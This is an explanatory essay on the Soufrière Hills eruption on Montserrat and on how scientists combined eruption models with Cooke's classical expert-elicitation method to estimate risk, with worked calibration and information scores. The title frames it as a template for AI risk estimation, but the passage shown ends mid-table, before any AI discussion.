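# Combining eruption models with expert elicitation at Montserrat, and its use as a template for AI risk estimates

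## The eruption at Montserrat and the advice it required

The Soufrière Hills volcano stands in the south of Montserrat, a British Overseas Territory in the eastern Caribbean. It began to erupt in July 1995, and within three years it had ruined the capital and driven two-thirds of the people off the island. The authorities needed to know how likely the volcano was to kill people, and where. Volcanologists had physical models for only parts of that question. For the rest they turned to structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them, and they used the answers together with model results to calculate casualty risk. People who estimate the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also have partial models and plenty of expert opinion, so the Montserrat procedure is a possible template for their work.

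### The eruption since 1995

Montserrat is 16 km long and covers 102 square km, according to the University of the West Indies' *The Soufrière Hills volcano*, and the capital, Plymouth, lay only 4 km from the volcano. Swarms of earthquakes had shaken the island in the 1890s, 1930s and 1960s, and scientists had repeatedly advised putting essential buildings in the north. Graham Ryan, director of the Montserrat Volcano Observatory (MVO), described this history in a 2026 talk, which the local news site Discover Montserrat covered in *Volcano Still Active, But Creating New Opportunities for Montserrat, Says MVO Director*. A 1987 hazard study again pointed out the danger to Plymouth. It had no effect on the authorities responsible for disaster planning, according to *An Evaluation of HMG's Response to the Montserrat Volcanic Emergency* (Clay, Barrow and colleagues, 1999), a review for the British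 aid ministry. After Hurricane Hugo wrecked the island in 1989, much of the rebuilding took place in Plymouth.

Earthquakes became more frequent about three years before the eruption, according to *The 1995-1998 eruption of the Soufriere Hills volcano, Montserrat, WI* (Robertson, Aspinall and colleagues, 2000). Steam explosions followed, then fresh lava, which built up over the vent in five separate phases. The dates of those phases below come from *An overview of the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (Wadge, Voight and colleagues, 2014), and most other dates come from Clay and colleagues.

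| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July 1995 | Steam explosions begin |
| 21 August 1995 | A large steam explosion; 5,000 people leave Plymouth and the south, and return in September |
| November 1995 to March 1998 | First phase of dome growth |
| 3 April 1996 | Third and final evacuation of Plymouth |
| 25 June 1997 | Pyroclastic flows kill nineteen people; the airport closes |
| July and August 1997 | Further activity destroys part of Plymouth; more districts evacuate |
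| 26 December 1997 | The largest event of the first phase, involving about 50 million cubic metres of material |
| November 1999 to July 2003 | Second phase of dome growth |
| August 2005 to April 2007 | Third phase |
| July 2008 to January 2009 | Fourth phase |
| October 2009 to February 2010 | Fifth phase |

Montserrat had 10,500 residents before the eruption according to Ryan, and about 12,000 according to *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015). By early 1998, roughly nine in ten had moved house at least once. The population fell to around 2,500 by Ryan's account and has since risen to about 5,000, largely through migration from elsewhere in the Caribbean. Nearly everyone now lives in the north, which was undeveloped before 1995.

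### What a lava dome does

The lava at Soufrière Hills is andesite. It rises at about 850°C from a reservoir about 6 km down, losing gas and crystallising on the way. By the time it reaches the surface, it is too stiff to flow away as Hawaiian lava does, so it piles up over the vent and forms a lava dome.

Domes grow in lobes, each pushing out in a particular direction. The front of a lobe is steep and unstable. Small pieces break off as rockfalls, but when a large part gives way, it shatters into a pyroclastic flow, an avalanche of ash, gas and rock that runs down whichever valley lies below. These flows commonly travel faster than 30 metres per second, at several hundred degrees. Surges, which are turbulent clouds of hot ash, ride above the flows and can spill over the valley sides. Sparks and Aspinall, who both took part in the Montserrat assessments, report in *Volcanic Activity* that,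 in historical data, about 90 per cent of people in areas hit directly by flows and surges died. They class a collapse as major if it involves at least 3 million cubic metres, because only flows of that size could reach populated areas.

Most major collapses came within hours or days of a pulse in the lava supply, and the direction of the newest lobe was a good guide to which valley was at risk. But several large collapses coincided with downpours. One of these, on 3 July 1998, came when the dome was not growing, so a pause in the eruption did not guarantee safety.

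Explosions happen when gas that cannot escape from the stiff magma builds up pressure until the magma bursts, throwing rocks up to 2 km from the summit and sending ash high into the air. Seventy-five such explosions occurred in one month in the autumn of 1997. Ash falls both from explosions and from the plumes above pyroclastic flows. About 1 cm of it commonly kills crops, and about 10 cm can bring down a roof. The fine dust also contains 10 to 25 per cent cristobalite, a form of silica that causes the lung disease silicosis. Heavy rain washes loose ash down the valleys as mudflows, a hazard that continues after an eruption has stopped.

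### What officials had to decide

British policy, which most islanders wanted, was to support people in staying on Montserrat for as long as some part of it was safe enough. Officials therefore had to draw a line across the island and redraw it as the dome changed. They also had to decide who could sleep near the line, who could work beyond it by day, and whether the port and the airport could stay in use.

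Officials tried a system of many small zones in 1996 and replaced it with three zones in 1997. Under the Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Definition Of Boundary Limits and Volcanic Risk Map for Soufriere Hills Volcano* (1997), nobody could enter the Exclusion Zone except for scientific monitoring and national security, while residents of the Central Zone had to have a hard hat, a dust mask and a quick way out at all hours. People in the Northern Zone could live and trade normally. Officials still faced similar decisions in early 2025, when they were considering sand mining, tourism and research in closed areas, according to ZJB Radio's *Scientific Advisory Committee (SAC) Report Highlights Possibility of Controlled Access*.

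Every option in these decisions carried some harm or risk. Moving people north protected them from pyroclastic flows but put them in crowded shelters, which held up to 1,600 people in August 1997. Keeping the airport open preserved a vital transport link but meant accepting that, in the worst case, a flow could arrive 90 seconds after a collapse began.

The word "unlikely" is of little use to an official weighing such costs, because it covers very different risks. Suppose a flow has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching a village within six months and would kill 90 per cent of the people there. Someone who stays in the village throughout faces a risk of death of about 1 in 22. If the chance of a flow is 1 in 2,000, the risk is about 1 in 2,200. Most people would call the flow unlikely in both cases, but evacuation is surely right in the first and may well be wrong in the second. Unlikely events also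 happen. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Overview of the Eruption at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (1997) reports that early in the eruption scientists put the probability of a significant explosive eruption at 10 per cent. The explosion came on 17 September 1996, and nobody had recognised the build-up to it.

### The quarrel at Guadeloupe

The reason for using a formal procedure with many experts, rather than asking a single trusted scientist for numbers, goes back to 1976, when earthquakes and steam explosions began at La Soufrière, a volcano on the neighbouring French island of Guadeloupe. One group of scientists, under the volcanologist Haroun Tazieff, judged that no major eruption would follow. Others thought that one might, with more than 70,000 people in danger, and advised evacuation. The authorities remembered the 1902 eruption of Montagne Pelée on Martinique, which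 killed as many as 29,000 people, and chose to evacuate. The evacuation lasted three months and cost several hundred million dollars, but magma never reached the surface.

The scientists had meanwhile fought in public with one another, with politicians and with the press. Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, recalls bitter recriminations and a serious loss of credibility for volcanology. Tazieff's forecast came true, but Sparks and Aspinall side with his opponents, who they think better understood how little anyone knew. The outcome alone cannot show whose judgment was better, because a scientist who gives a major eruption a one in five chance has not made a mistake if it doesn't happen.

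In a paper presented in 1993 and published in 1994, Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo proposed that volcanologists in a crisis should stop struggling for a consensus and use the classical model. Roger Cooke had developed this method at Delft University of Technology, and it originated in risk work for the European Space Agency. Each expert gives probabilities individually and also answers test questions with known answers, which measure how well the expert judges uncertainty. Experts who do better on the test questions get more weight in the combined result, regardless of how loud or famous they are. The authorities then receive a single distribution, which is wider when the experts disagree.

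Soufrière Hills erupted the year after the paper came out, and Aspinall became the risk methods specialist on the panel that assessed the volcano. Much of the published record of the procedure, including this account of why it was needed, therefore comes from people who designed it or carried it out.

### The advisers and the volcano's present state

Before 1995, only the Seismic Research Unit of the University of the West Indies in Trinidad monitored the volcano, and it had limited means. Ten days after the first explosions, the USGS's *Volcano Watch — Soufriere Hills, Montserrat* (1995) announced that five scientists and technicians from the US Geological Survey were joining the team. The MVO grew out of this joint team. It was a loose association in July 1995, had a management structure by the autumn of 1996 and became a statutory body of the Government of Montserrat in 1999. Its staff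 monitor the volcano and give the day-to-day advice on hazards.

A separate group assesses the longer-term risks. The Risk Assessment Panel carried out the first comprehensive risk assessment in December 1997, after the deaths of that June and the explosions that followed. The Scientific Advisory Committee (SAC) replaced it in 2003. The British government, which is responsible for the risks the volcano poses to islanders, appointed both. The SAC usually met every six months during the eruption; it now makes one assessment a year, funded by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, according to COMET's *Montserrat Volcano Observatory*. Aspinall and Wadge concede that splitting the work between an observatory and an outside committee is unusual. They defend the arrangement because the committee adds independent expertise and long experience, though it depends on the MVO for data.

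The SAC held its thirtieth meeting from 24 to 28 November 2025. Discover Montserrat's *Preliminary Statement on the Soufrière Hills Volcano from SAC 30* reports that unrest was low and much the same as a year earlier. The committee thought that magma was still pressurising the reservoir, but the ground was swelling more slowly than before and the gas vents on the dome were cooling. Cooling can seal the paths by which gas escapes and lead to steam explosions without warning, though these would probably affect only the upper slopes. Pyroclastic flows reaching the lower slopes were "highly unlikely to occur without warning signs", and lava could still return in the longer term. The tone had been more guarded in 2022. Discover Montserrat's *Increased Volcanic Activity Unlikely in the Coming Year, Says Scientific Advisory Committee* (2022) reports that the incoming chair, Eliza Calder, defended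 the closed zone by saying that the dome could collapse "with little or no warning".

In 2026 Ryan gave a 15.6 per cent chance of significant volcanic activity within a year and about a 48 per cent chance of renewed activity within 30 years, according to Discover Montserrat. These figures are hard to reconcile. A steady 15.6 per cent a year comes to more than 99 per cent over 30 years, whereas 48 per cent over 30 years corresponds to only about 2 per cent a year. Perhaps the one-year figure refers to a steam explosion and the 30-year figure to the return of lava. A precise percentage is not much more informative than "unlikely" unless the event is exactly defined.

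### Two kinds of uncertainty, and how experts state them

Even a well-defined probability mixes two kinds of uncertainty that volcanologists try to keep apart. One kind, aleatory uncertainty, comes from the random variability of a process. If the volcano explodes on some day next March, the wind on that day will determine which villages the ash covers. Weather records give the odds for each wind direction, but a longer record would not reveal which way the wind will blow that day.

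Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about a process. Hotter magma from greater depth had reheated the reservoir under Montserrat, but at the end of 1997 the scientists did not know whether this magma was still arriving or had arrived decades or centuries earlier. The answer bore on how long the eruption would last and how violent it could become. Better measurements might have settled the question, but the authorities could not wait for them, so the scientists had to express their uncertainty in numbers.

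In the classical model, experts usually give three quantiles rather than a single best guess, which would not show how unsure they are. The r quantile of an uncertain quantity X is the smallest number x for which the expert's probability that X is at most x equals r. Suppose an expert is asked how many more months a dome will grow, and answers 4, 20 and 150 for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert then sees a 5% chance that growth will stop within 4 months, a 50% chance that it will stop within 20, and a 5% chance that it will last longer than 150. The range from 4 to 150 months, which holds 90% of the expert's probability, extends much further above 20 months than below it, as it should, since a few dome eruptions go on for decades.

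## What the eruption models could calculate and what they left open

To estimate the chance of a pyroclastic flow reaching a village, the scientists at Montserrat needed to know the pressure in the magma chamber, how fast magma would rise through the conduit (the channel from the chamber to the surface), when and in which direction the dome would collapse, and how far the resulting flow would run. They could use physics to calculate some of these well and others hardly at all. The models generally worked better above ground than below it, because above ground the scientists could watch the same process many times and correct their calculations.

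### The chamber and the conduit

The scientists who carried out the December 1997 assessment knew the depth of the magma's source better than any other underground quantity. They put it at 5 to 6 km because the minerals in the lava form only at the pressures found there, and the water content of melt trapped inside the crystals indicated the same pressures. They could not say how big the chamber was. A large, fairly shallow chamber should deform the ground for kilometres around as its pressure changes, but in March 1997 the Montserrat Volcano Observatory reported that points more than about 1 km from the dome had hardly moved horizontally since 1972. The ground close to the dome moved a great deal, but shallow processes caused that movement and masked any signal from deeper down.

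Magma can erupt only if the pressure in the chamber exceeds the pressure from the weight of the magma column above it. The scientists could only estimate a range for this excess, called the driving pressure. It had to be more than about 4 megapascals (MPa), roughly 40 times atmospheric pressure, because it was supporting a dome 250 m high. It was probably below about 20 MPa, the strength of the surrounding rock. They did not know how it had changed since 1995.

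To get from pressure to eruption rate, volcanologists start from the law for slow flow through a round pipe, which Wylie, Voight and Whitehead, in *Instability of Magma Flow from Volatile-Dependent Viscosity* (1999), apply to Montserrat:

Q = πr⁴ΔP / 8μL

Here Q is the volume flowing per second, r the radius of the pipe, ΔP the driving pressure, μ the viscosity of the magma and L the length of the pipe. The flow depends on the fourth power of the radius, so it is very sensitive to the width of the conduit, which nobody can measure directly. The 1997 assessment put the cross-section at 1,000 to 1,500 square metres, with an error of up to a factor of two. In terms of the area A = πr², the law is Q = A²ΔP / 8πμL. If the true area could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, the flow could be anywhere from a quarter to four times the calculated value, a sixteenfold range. The scientists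 also did not know whether the conduit was a tube or a long, narrow crack. Flow through a crack rises with the cube of its width, so a crack twice as wide as supposed carries eight times as much magma.

Viscosity was even harder to model, because the scientists thought it might change by more than nine orders of magnitude as the magma lost gas and crystallised on the way up. Near the surface, magma behaves partly like a solid, and the flow laws for such material were not well established.

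Researchers therefore often started from the measured eruption rate and calculated the pressure needed to produce it. *Magma Flow Instability and Cyclic Activity at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (1999), by Voight and a large team of Montserrat scientists, used a measured rate of 5 to 8 cubic metres per second, an assumed conduit radius of 15 m and an average viscosity of 5 to 10 million pascal seconds. With these values, the pressure falls by 1,300 to 4,000 pascals for each metre of conduit. Over 5 km, and with another 5 MPa for the weight of the dome, the driving pressure is 11 to 25 MPa. The same calculation gives 7 to 11 MPa for a radius of 20 m. For a radius of 10 m, the value that Wylie and colleagues chose, it gives 37 to 107 MPa, far more than the rock could withstand. Such a calculation can rule out some combinations of width and pressure, but it can't forecast next year's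 eruption rate, because the rate is one of its inputs. It also can't show why the rate varied in the past, since a change in pressure, viscosity or width could explain the variations equally well.

### Models of the pressure cycles

Conduit physics was more successful at explaining the volcano's rhythms. In 1996 and 1997 the volcano went through hundreds of cycles, each lasting 3 to 30 hours. The ground near the crater swelled and a swarm of shallow earthquakes began. Around the time the swelling peaked, the ground started to sink again, and rockfalls and pyroclastic flows became more frequent. Voight's team attributed the cycles to a plug of stiffened magma near the top of the conduit. The plug holds back the magma below until the plug slides out or shatters in an explosion, and then fresh magma rises and stiffens to form a new one.

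Wylie and colleagues modelled a version of this idea mathematically. Their conduit has two parts. The lower 5 km receives a steady 10 cubic metres of magma per second and can stretch, so it stores pressure. The upper 400 m provides almost all the resistance, and magma there loses its gas over about an hour. Magma moving slowly through the upper part has time to lose gas and stiffen, which keeps the flow slow while pressure builds below. Once the pressure is high enough to speed up the flow, the magma has less time to lose gas and stays runnier. Resistance falls, lava surges out and the pressure drops. Each modelled cycle takes about 12 hours, well within the observed range.

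The agreement depends on inputs known only to an order of magnitude. One of them, which Wylie and colleagues call β, measures how strongly the viscosity responds to gas loss. They set it at 5.6, the average of the values from three earlier models, which ranged from 3.8 to 7.5. At 3.8 the cycles almost disappear, and at 3.4 or below they cannot occur. Someone using the model before the eruption, with the same range of inputs, could not have predicted with any confidence whether the volcano would pulse.

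Once the cycles were under way, though, scientists could use them to forecast activity over hours. The amount of swelling and the intensity of the earthquakes indicated how much pressure had built up, and the tilt cycle helped scientists anticipate the large flow that swept into Plymouth on 3 August 1997. Most cycles did not bring a major collapse, and scientists could not tell from the cycles how probable it was that the next one would.

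The volcano also had slower cycles. For substantial periods, the pulses of lava that accompanied most major collapses came every six to seven weeks (Melnik and Sparks, 2005). *Periodic behavior in lava dome eruptions* (Barmin, Melnik and Sparks, 2002) modelled alternations between high and low activity over months to years, and its simulations resembled the records of two other dome-building volcanoes, Mount St Helens and Santiaguito. Sparks helped develop that model, but he and Aspinall acknowledge its limits. They write that a skilled modeller with many adjustable parameters can easily fit an existing record, and that a different model may fit it just as well.

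They also worried that some conduit models have more than one solution for the same conditions. Near a threshold, a volcano may jump from quiet extrusion to explosion after a change too small to measure. Thomas (2019) likewise found that changing the water content, crystal content or conduit shape in a model could make the eruption more or less violent.

This uncertainty mattered most for the worst case, an explosion far larger than any since 1995. Such an explosion seemed unlikely because crystals made up 60 to 70 per cent of the Montserrat magma, while magmas that feed large, sustained explosions usually have few crystals and are not known to have more than about 35 per cent. But the Chilean volcano Lascar exploded in 1993, nine years after its dome had appeared, with over ten times the intensity of Montserrat's 1996 explosion. The scientists concluded that they could not rule out such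 an event at Soufrière Hills, but none of their models gave its probability.

### Ash fall

The ash models were much better. The scientists used the explosion of 17 September 1996 as the reference event for these models. Observers estimated that its ash column was between 11.5 and 14 km high. The scientists could estimate the eruption rate from the column's height, because a hotter and larger supply of ash and gas drives a column higher, and a simple power law relates height to eruption rate. They took 13 km as the average height and calculated a rate of 7.5 million kg per second. They estimated the erupted volume at about 3 million cubic metres.

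The height of an eruption column increases roughly with the fourth root of the eruption rate. The observed range of heights therefore leaves about a twofold uncertainty in the rate, which is small compared with the uncertainties in the conduit. Theory and a large set of historical eruptions gave similar values for the constants in this relationship, so the scientists could check the physics without relying on data from Montserrat.

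The next step was to calculate how thick the ash would be at a given place. Deposits thin exponentially away from a volcano:

thickness at distance x = T₀ × 2^(−x/d)

T₀ is the thickness extrapolated back to the vent, and d is the distance over which the thickness halves. If d is 2 km and 16 cm of ash falls 3 km from the vent, then 8 cm falls at 5 km and 1 cm at 11 km. Roofs at 3 km would be at serious risk of collapsing, while the damage at 11 km would mainly be to crops. Taller columns spread their ash more widely, so they have a larger d. The scientists took this relationship from measured deposits because they did not yet trust the theory enough to apply it directly. They used old deposits on Martinique to estimate how much wind stretches the pattern, and weather data for 1979 to 1995 to get the probability of each wind direction and speed.

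For larger explosions, the modellers scaled up from their reference event, the explosion of September 1996. In global data, an eruption X times as intense as another typically produces about 2.5X times as much material, so they assumed that an explosion 100 times as intense as the reference event would erupt 250 times as much. These rules let them estimate the ash from an explosion of any size, but someone else had to supply the probability of the explosion.

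Bonadonna, Macedonio and Sparks published a fuller computer model in 2002. As Sparks and Aspinall describe it, the model simulates ash released both from explosions at the crater and from the clouds above pyroclastic flows, and calculates how the wind carries and spreads it. The modellers adjusted its parameters until it reproduced the ash thicknesses measured between June 1996 and June 1997. They then assumed that the activity of 1996 to 1998 would repeat, and ran the model several hundred times with different winds drawn from the records. These runs produced a map of the probability that enough ash to damage crops or roofs would build up within three years.

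Scientists could validate this part of the chain because ash fell often, in known winds, and left a layer they could measure. They could also test it against other eruptions. But the probabilities on the map accounted only for variation in the wind. The calculation assumed a single scenario for the volcanic activity and did not estimate how likely that scenario was. The map also assumed that rain or sweeping cleared the ash between falls.

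### Pyroclastic flows

The simplest tool for pyroclastic flows, the main threat to life, was a statistical relationship between the volume of past collapses and how far the resulting flows had travelled. A somewhat more elaborate computer model simulated debris sliding under gravity across a digital map of the island. The modellers adjusted its three friction parameters until the simulated flows matched real ones, and could then run it for collapses that had not happened yet. Using these tools and its own discussion, the panel concluded in 2002 that a collapse of 3 million cubic metres towards the northwest would probably reach the lower Belham Valley, where people lived, and that one of 10 million would continue to the sea.

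Later studies used TITAN2D, a program that treats a flow as a sheet of dry grains and calculates its depth and momentum at each point on the ground. The user must supply the terrain, the volume of the flow, its initial direction and two friction angles, one for grains rubbing against each other and one for grains rubbing against the ground. From these, the program calculates the area the flow would cover, but it does not predict the size, direction or date of the next collapse.

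Even the calibration was uncertain. A dome collapse usually happens in several pulses. There were three main ones within 20 minutes on 25 June 1997, and geologists could usually measure only the total deposit. If they matched the run-out of one pulse to the volume of all the pulses, they got the friction wrong. The fitted friction values also reflected effects of the landscape that the model left out, so they might not hold in another valley.

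The largest gap in the models was surges, the ash clouds that can spill out of a valley. Sparks and Aspinall report that no quantitative model of them was available in 2004. Their spread seemed to depend on both the pressure inside the dome and the volume of the collapse, and wind and topography also affected it. A surge could settle and form a second dense flow down a different valley. A house on a ridge might therefore be safe in every simulation but still lie in the path of a surge, and the panel had to judge that danger from past cases.

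### Statistics in place of physics

Officials planning a new capital wanted to know how long the eruption would last, but no physical model could predict this. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory wrote in March 1997 that there was "no rational basis for predicting the length of the eruption". The scientists did have a record of other eruptions. In the December 1997 assessment they noted that 167 historic dome eruptions had lasted five years on average, while those at other Caribbean volcanoes had lasted two to four. Soufrière Hills had produced about half a cubic kilometre of lava in each of five major prehistoric dome eruptions. At the rate of lava production at the time, the eruption would match that volume in another three years.

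A few dome eruptions last for decades or centuries, so the average of five years is a poor guide. Sparks and Aspinall compiled the durations of 137 dome eruptions, of which only 15 had lasted more than five years. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the long ones. In this distribution, very large values are rare but much more likely than under a bell curve. The Montserrat eruption had lasted 94 months by then. On this evidence alone, they gave a 3 per cent chance that it would end within six months, a 50 per cent chance that it would last 20 years or longer, and a 5 per cent chance that it would last more than 180 years.

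In *The Longevity of Lava Dome Eruptions* (2016), Wolpert, Ogburn and Calder repeated the exercise with 177 eruptions. Under the generalised Pareto distribution, the probability that an eruption lasts longer than t years is

P(T > t) = (1 + t/β)^(−α)

For volcanoes that erupt andesite, as Soufrière Hills does, the estimates are 0.58 for α and 0.60 years for β. (This β is unrelated to the one in the conduit model.) In this model, the longer an eruption has lasted, the longer it should be expected to continue. With these values, the median remaining time is 3.7 years for an eruption that has lasted one year and about 24 years for one that has lasted ten.

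The distribution also has no finite mean when α is 1 or less. The average duration keeps rising as the list of eruptions grows and very long ones are added, so the five-year figure partly reflected which eruptions happened to be on the list. The estimate of α is sensitive to whether ongoing eruptions are included. Using the 94 andesite eruptions that had ended, Wolpert and colleagues estimated α at 1.09, which implies a mean of about 13 years. Adding 11 that were still going lowered α to 0.58 and made the mean infinite. They were right to add them, because leaving out unfinished eruptions removes many of the longest ones.

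Wolpert and colleagues' preferred model put the median remaining duration of the Soufrière Hills eruption at 35 years from March 2015, with a 50 per cent chance that the true figure lay between 10 and 139 years. This forecast is hard to compare with the earlier one because Wolpert and colleagues counted long pauses as part of an eruption if unrest continued, whereas Sparks and Aspinall had studied shorter episodes of dome building. Under the broader definition, the eruption was still going on in 2015, five years after lava had stopped emerging.

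Statistics also helped over much shorter periods. The 75 explosions of September and October 1997 came 9.5 hours apart on average, but the gaps ranged from 4 to 33 hours. Sparks and Aspinall report that a log-logistic distribution fitted these gaps very well. Under this distribution, the probability of a gap longer than t hours is 1/(1 + (t/9)⁴), so about 6 per cent of gaps should exceed 18 hours. The fit suggested that gas builds up pressure after each explosion but also leaks away, so that after a long enough wait another explosion becomes less likely. The formula applied only while the sequence continued and could not predict when it would end.

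### Estimating the hazard after the lava stopped

The most complete attempt to combine statistics with flow physics came after the eruption had gone quiet. In *Volcanic Hazard Assessment for an Eruption Hiatus, or Post-eruption Unrest Context* (2020), Spiller, Wolpert and colleagues asked how likely the remaining dome was to collapse and which places a flow would reach. The Scientific Advisory Committee needed the answers for decisions about reopening parts of the south.

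Spiller and colleagues first modeled the timing of flows. The record contained 931 flows that had run at least 1 km, the last in March 2013. Even in its less active periods before then, the volcano had produced about 31 such flows a year, and at that rate seven years without one would be practically impossible. Either the eruption had ended or flows had become far rarer. The model assumed that flows occur at random at a constant average rate, λ, and stop when the eruption ends, on an unknown date. For that date, they used the distribution of durations from other dome eruptions, updated for the years of quiet at Montserrat.

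Nobody knew λ, so Spiller and colleagues looked for the value that gave the highest risk. A rate of one flow a year would almost certainly have produced a flow since 2013 if the eruption were still going, so the absence of flows suggests that it has ended. At one flow a century, a flow is unlikely even if the eruption continues. Between these rates, they found that the chance of at least one flow within five years peaked at 9.5 per cent, at about one flow every 12 years. At one flow a decade, they put the probability that the eruption had already ended at 67 per cent.

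These figures appear to rest on an error. If the eruption ended before 2020, the relevant evidence is the absence of flows between the last flow and the end date. If it ends later, the relevant evidence is the seven years without flows observed so far, which have probability e^(−7λ) whatever the end date. The published formula instead multiplies the weight of these later end dates by e^(−λT), where T is the end date, as if scientists had already observed no flows up to T.

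Correcting this, with the same values of α and β, lowers the probability that the eruption had ended from 67 to about 24 per cent, at a rate of one flow a decade. The upper limit on the probability of a flow within five years rises from 9.5 to about 43 per cent, at a rate of roughly one flow every four years. The corrected limit is high because, under the duration distribution, an eruption that has lasted nearly 18 years has only a 17 per cent chance of ending in the next seven. In either case most of the flows would be small, as only about 5 per cent involve 3 million cubic metres or more under the volume distribution that Spiller and colleagues fitted.

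The second half of their method was to find out which places such flows would cover. They ran TITAN2D about 2,000 times, with volumes and directions spread across the whole plausible range. A single run takes minutes to hours on a supercomputer, and a risk calculation may need millions of runs. They therefore built a statistical emulator, which takes milliseconds to estimate the result of an untried run from the results of similar runs. The emulator was a Gaussian process, which draws a smooth surface through known points. It matches TITAN2D exactly at the inputs they ran, and between those inputs it gives a best estimate with a margin of error.

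Using the emulator, they repeated the calculation for random volumes and directions at every point on a 200 m grid, then combined the results with the timing model to produce hazard maps for the next one, five and twenty years. They made separate maps for flows heading due east, where most had gone before, flows heading northwest, and flows equally likely to go in any direction. The estimates below give the chances in a million that a flow reaches Plymouth, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

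| Direction of flows | 1 year | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due east | 8.6 (0.012 to 62) | 32 (0.044 to 240) | 60 (0.071 to 440) |
| Northwest | 260 (11 to 1,100) | 980 (43 to 4,200) | 1,800 (80 to 7,600) |
| Any direction equally likely | 150 (9.4 to 630) | 580 (38 to 2,400) | 1,100 (66 to 4,400) |

The maps assume one flow a decade. At that rate, correcting the timing model would roughly triple the one-year and five-year values. The direction of the flows, which the user has to choose, matters far more, since flows to the northwest are about 30 times as likely to reach Plymouth as flows to the east. Among the quantities that the model treats as uncertain, flow volume contributes more to the spread at Plymouth than eruption duration does.

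Spiller and colleagues say their one-year probabilities are in line with those the Scientific Advisory Committee obtained from its experts. They find this reassuring but do not call it a validation. The agreement is fairly weak support, because if flows are equally likely in any direction, the top of the one-year interval is 67 times the bottom, and quite different estimates would also have agreed with it.

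Better arithmetic would not remove the method's other limits. It assumes a constant rate of collapse, so it does not account for the lava returning, which would make collapses much more frequent. The distribution of collapse volumes comes from the years up to 2013, mostly from when the dome was growing, but collapses are now more likely to be caused by rain, earthquakes or rock weakened by hot fluids. The simulations leave out explosions, and TITAN2D models dense flows but not the surges above them.

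### Quantities that no model supplied

The models used on Montserrat could estimate how much ash a given explosion would drop on a roof, and how far a given collapse would run down a valley. To turn those results into a risk of death, the scientists still needed several numbers that no model gave them:

- the probability of a major collapse within the next six months, while the dome was growing
- the probability that the collapse would go down one valley rather than another
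- the area that a surge would cover beyond the main flow
- the probability of an explosion much larger than that of September 1996, or of a blast directed sideways
- the remaining life of this particular eruption, beyond what the record of other volcanoes suggested
- the probability that lava would return after a pause

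## How Cooke's classical model turns test answers into weights

Experts can supply numbers that no model gives. In Cooke's classical model, they are tested on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. They also answer target questions, which are the ones that matter for the risk assessment and whose answers nobody knows. Experts usually answer both with 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. Scientists at Montserrat answered seed questions about volcanic hazards in the first weeks of the crisis.

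The formulas below follow *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix drawn from Cooke's 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, rather than Aspinall's 2006 chapter. The chapter uses the same symbol for how badly an expert's quantiles fit the true answers and for how narrow the expert's ranges are, so applying its formulas literally would give experts extra weight for a bad fit.

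### The calibration score

An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers to a question into four intervals. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true answer has a 5% chance of falling in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. These expected shares are p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). After N seed questions, the analyst counts the true answers in each interval and divides by N to get the observed shares, s. The discrepancy between the two is

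I(s, p) = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where the sum runs over the four intervals and an empty interval contributes zero. The discrepancy is zero if the shares match exactly, and grows as they move apart.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert will show some discrepancy by luck. If the true answers fall into the intervals independently, with probabilities p, then 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution exceeds the expert's value of 2N × I(s, p). The closer the score is to 0, the harder it is to explain the mismatch by luck.

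Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. For expert A, the true answers fall (1, 4, 4, 1) across the four intervals, so two of the ten lie outside A's 90% ranges. A's discrepancy is 0.044, which gives 2N × I = 0.89 and a calibration score of 0.83. For expert B, the true answers fall (3, 2, 2, 3), so six lie outside B's ranges. B's discrepancy is 0.751, which gives 2N × I = 15.0 and a score of 0.0018.

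No expert can beat A's score on ten questions, because the counts must be whole numbers and so can't match the ideal 0.5 and 4.5. An expert whose ranges caught all ten answers, five on each side of the median, would score only 0.55, since 90% ranges should miss one answer in ten on average. Bias lowers the score much further. If all ten answers fell between the 5% quantile and the median, the expert would score 0.001, even though the ranges caught every answer, because every median guess was too high.

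With only ten questions, an expert's score depends a lot on luck. If A's two misses had fallen on the same side, with counts of (2, 4, 4, 0), the score would have been 0.30 instead of 0.83. A well-calibrated expert with two misses has an even chance of both falling on the same side. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, accepts that ten questions can reveal only gross differences between experts, but argues that the differences usually are gross. The appendix covers 49 studies carried out since 2006, in which the scores of the best and worst experts in the same study generally differed by a factor of 10,000 or more. Only 140 of the 530 experts would have passed a conventional statistical test of calibration, which requires a score of at least 0.05.

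### The information score

Calibration alone would not distinguish a knowledgeable expert from one who gives honest but very wide ranges. The information score therefore measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, if known, and usually widens it by 10% of its length at each end. This is the background range. The analyst then spreads each expert's probability evenly within each of the four intervals, so as to assume as little as possible beyond what the expert said. If interval k takes up a share rₖ of the background range, the score for that question is

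Inf = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

and the expert's overall score is the average over the questions. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the analyst does the same with logarithms.

Suppose a seed question asks how many months a certain past eruption lasted. The panel's lowest quantile is 10 and its highest is 110, and the true answer lies between them, so the background range is 0 to 120. Expert A answers 36, 60 and 84. These divide the background range into shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, which gives an information score of 0.55. Expert B answers 48, 60 and 72, a range half as wide, and scores 1.15.

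The information score doesn't measure whether the expert was right, so anyone can raise it by giving narrower ranges. It also depends on the rest of the panel, because one extreme answer widens the background range and raises everyone else's score.

### Weights and the pooled distribution

An expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off, α, gets a weight of zero. For each of the other experts, the analyst multiplies the calibration score by the information score, then divides the product by the sum of all these products so that the weights add up to one. In the table, the cut-off is zero, and B's average information score over the ten questions is exactly twice A's.

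| | Expert A | Expert B |
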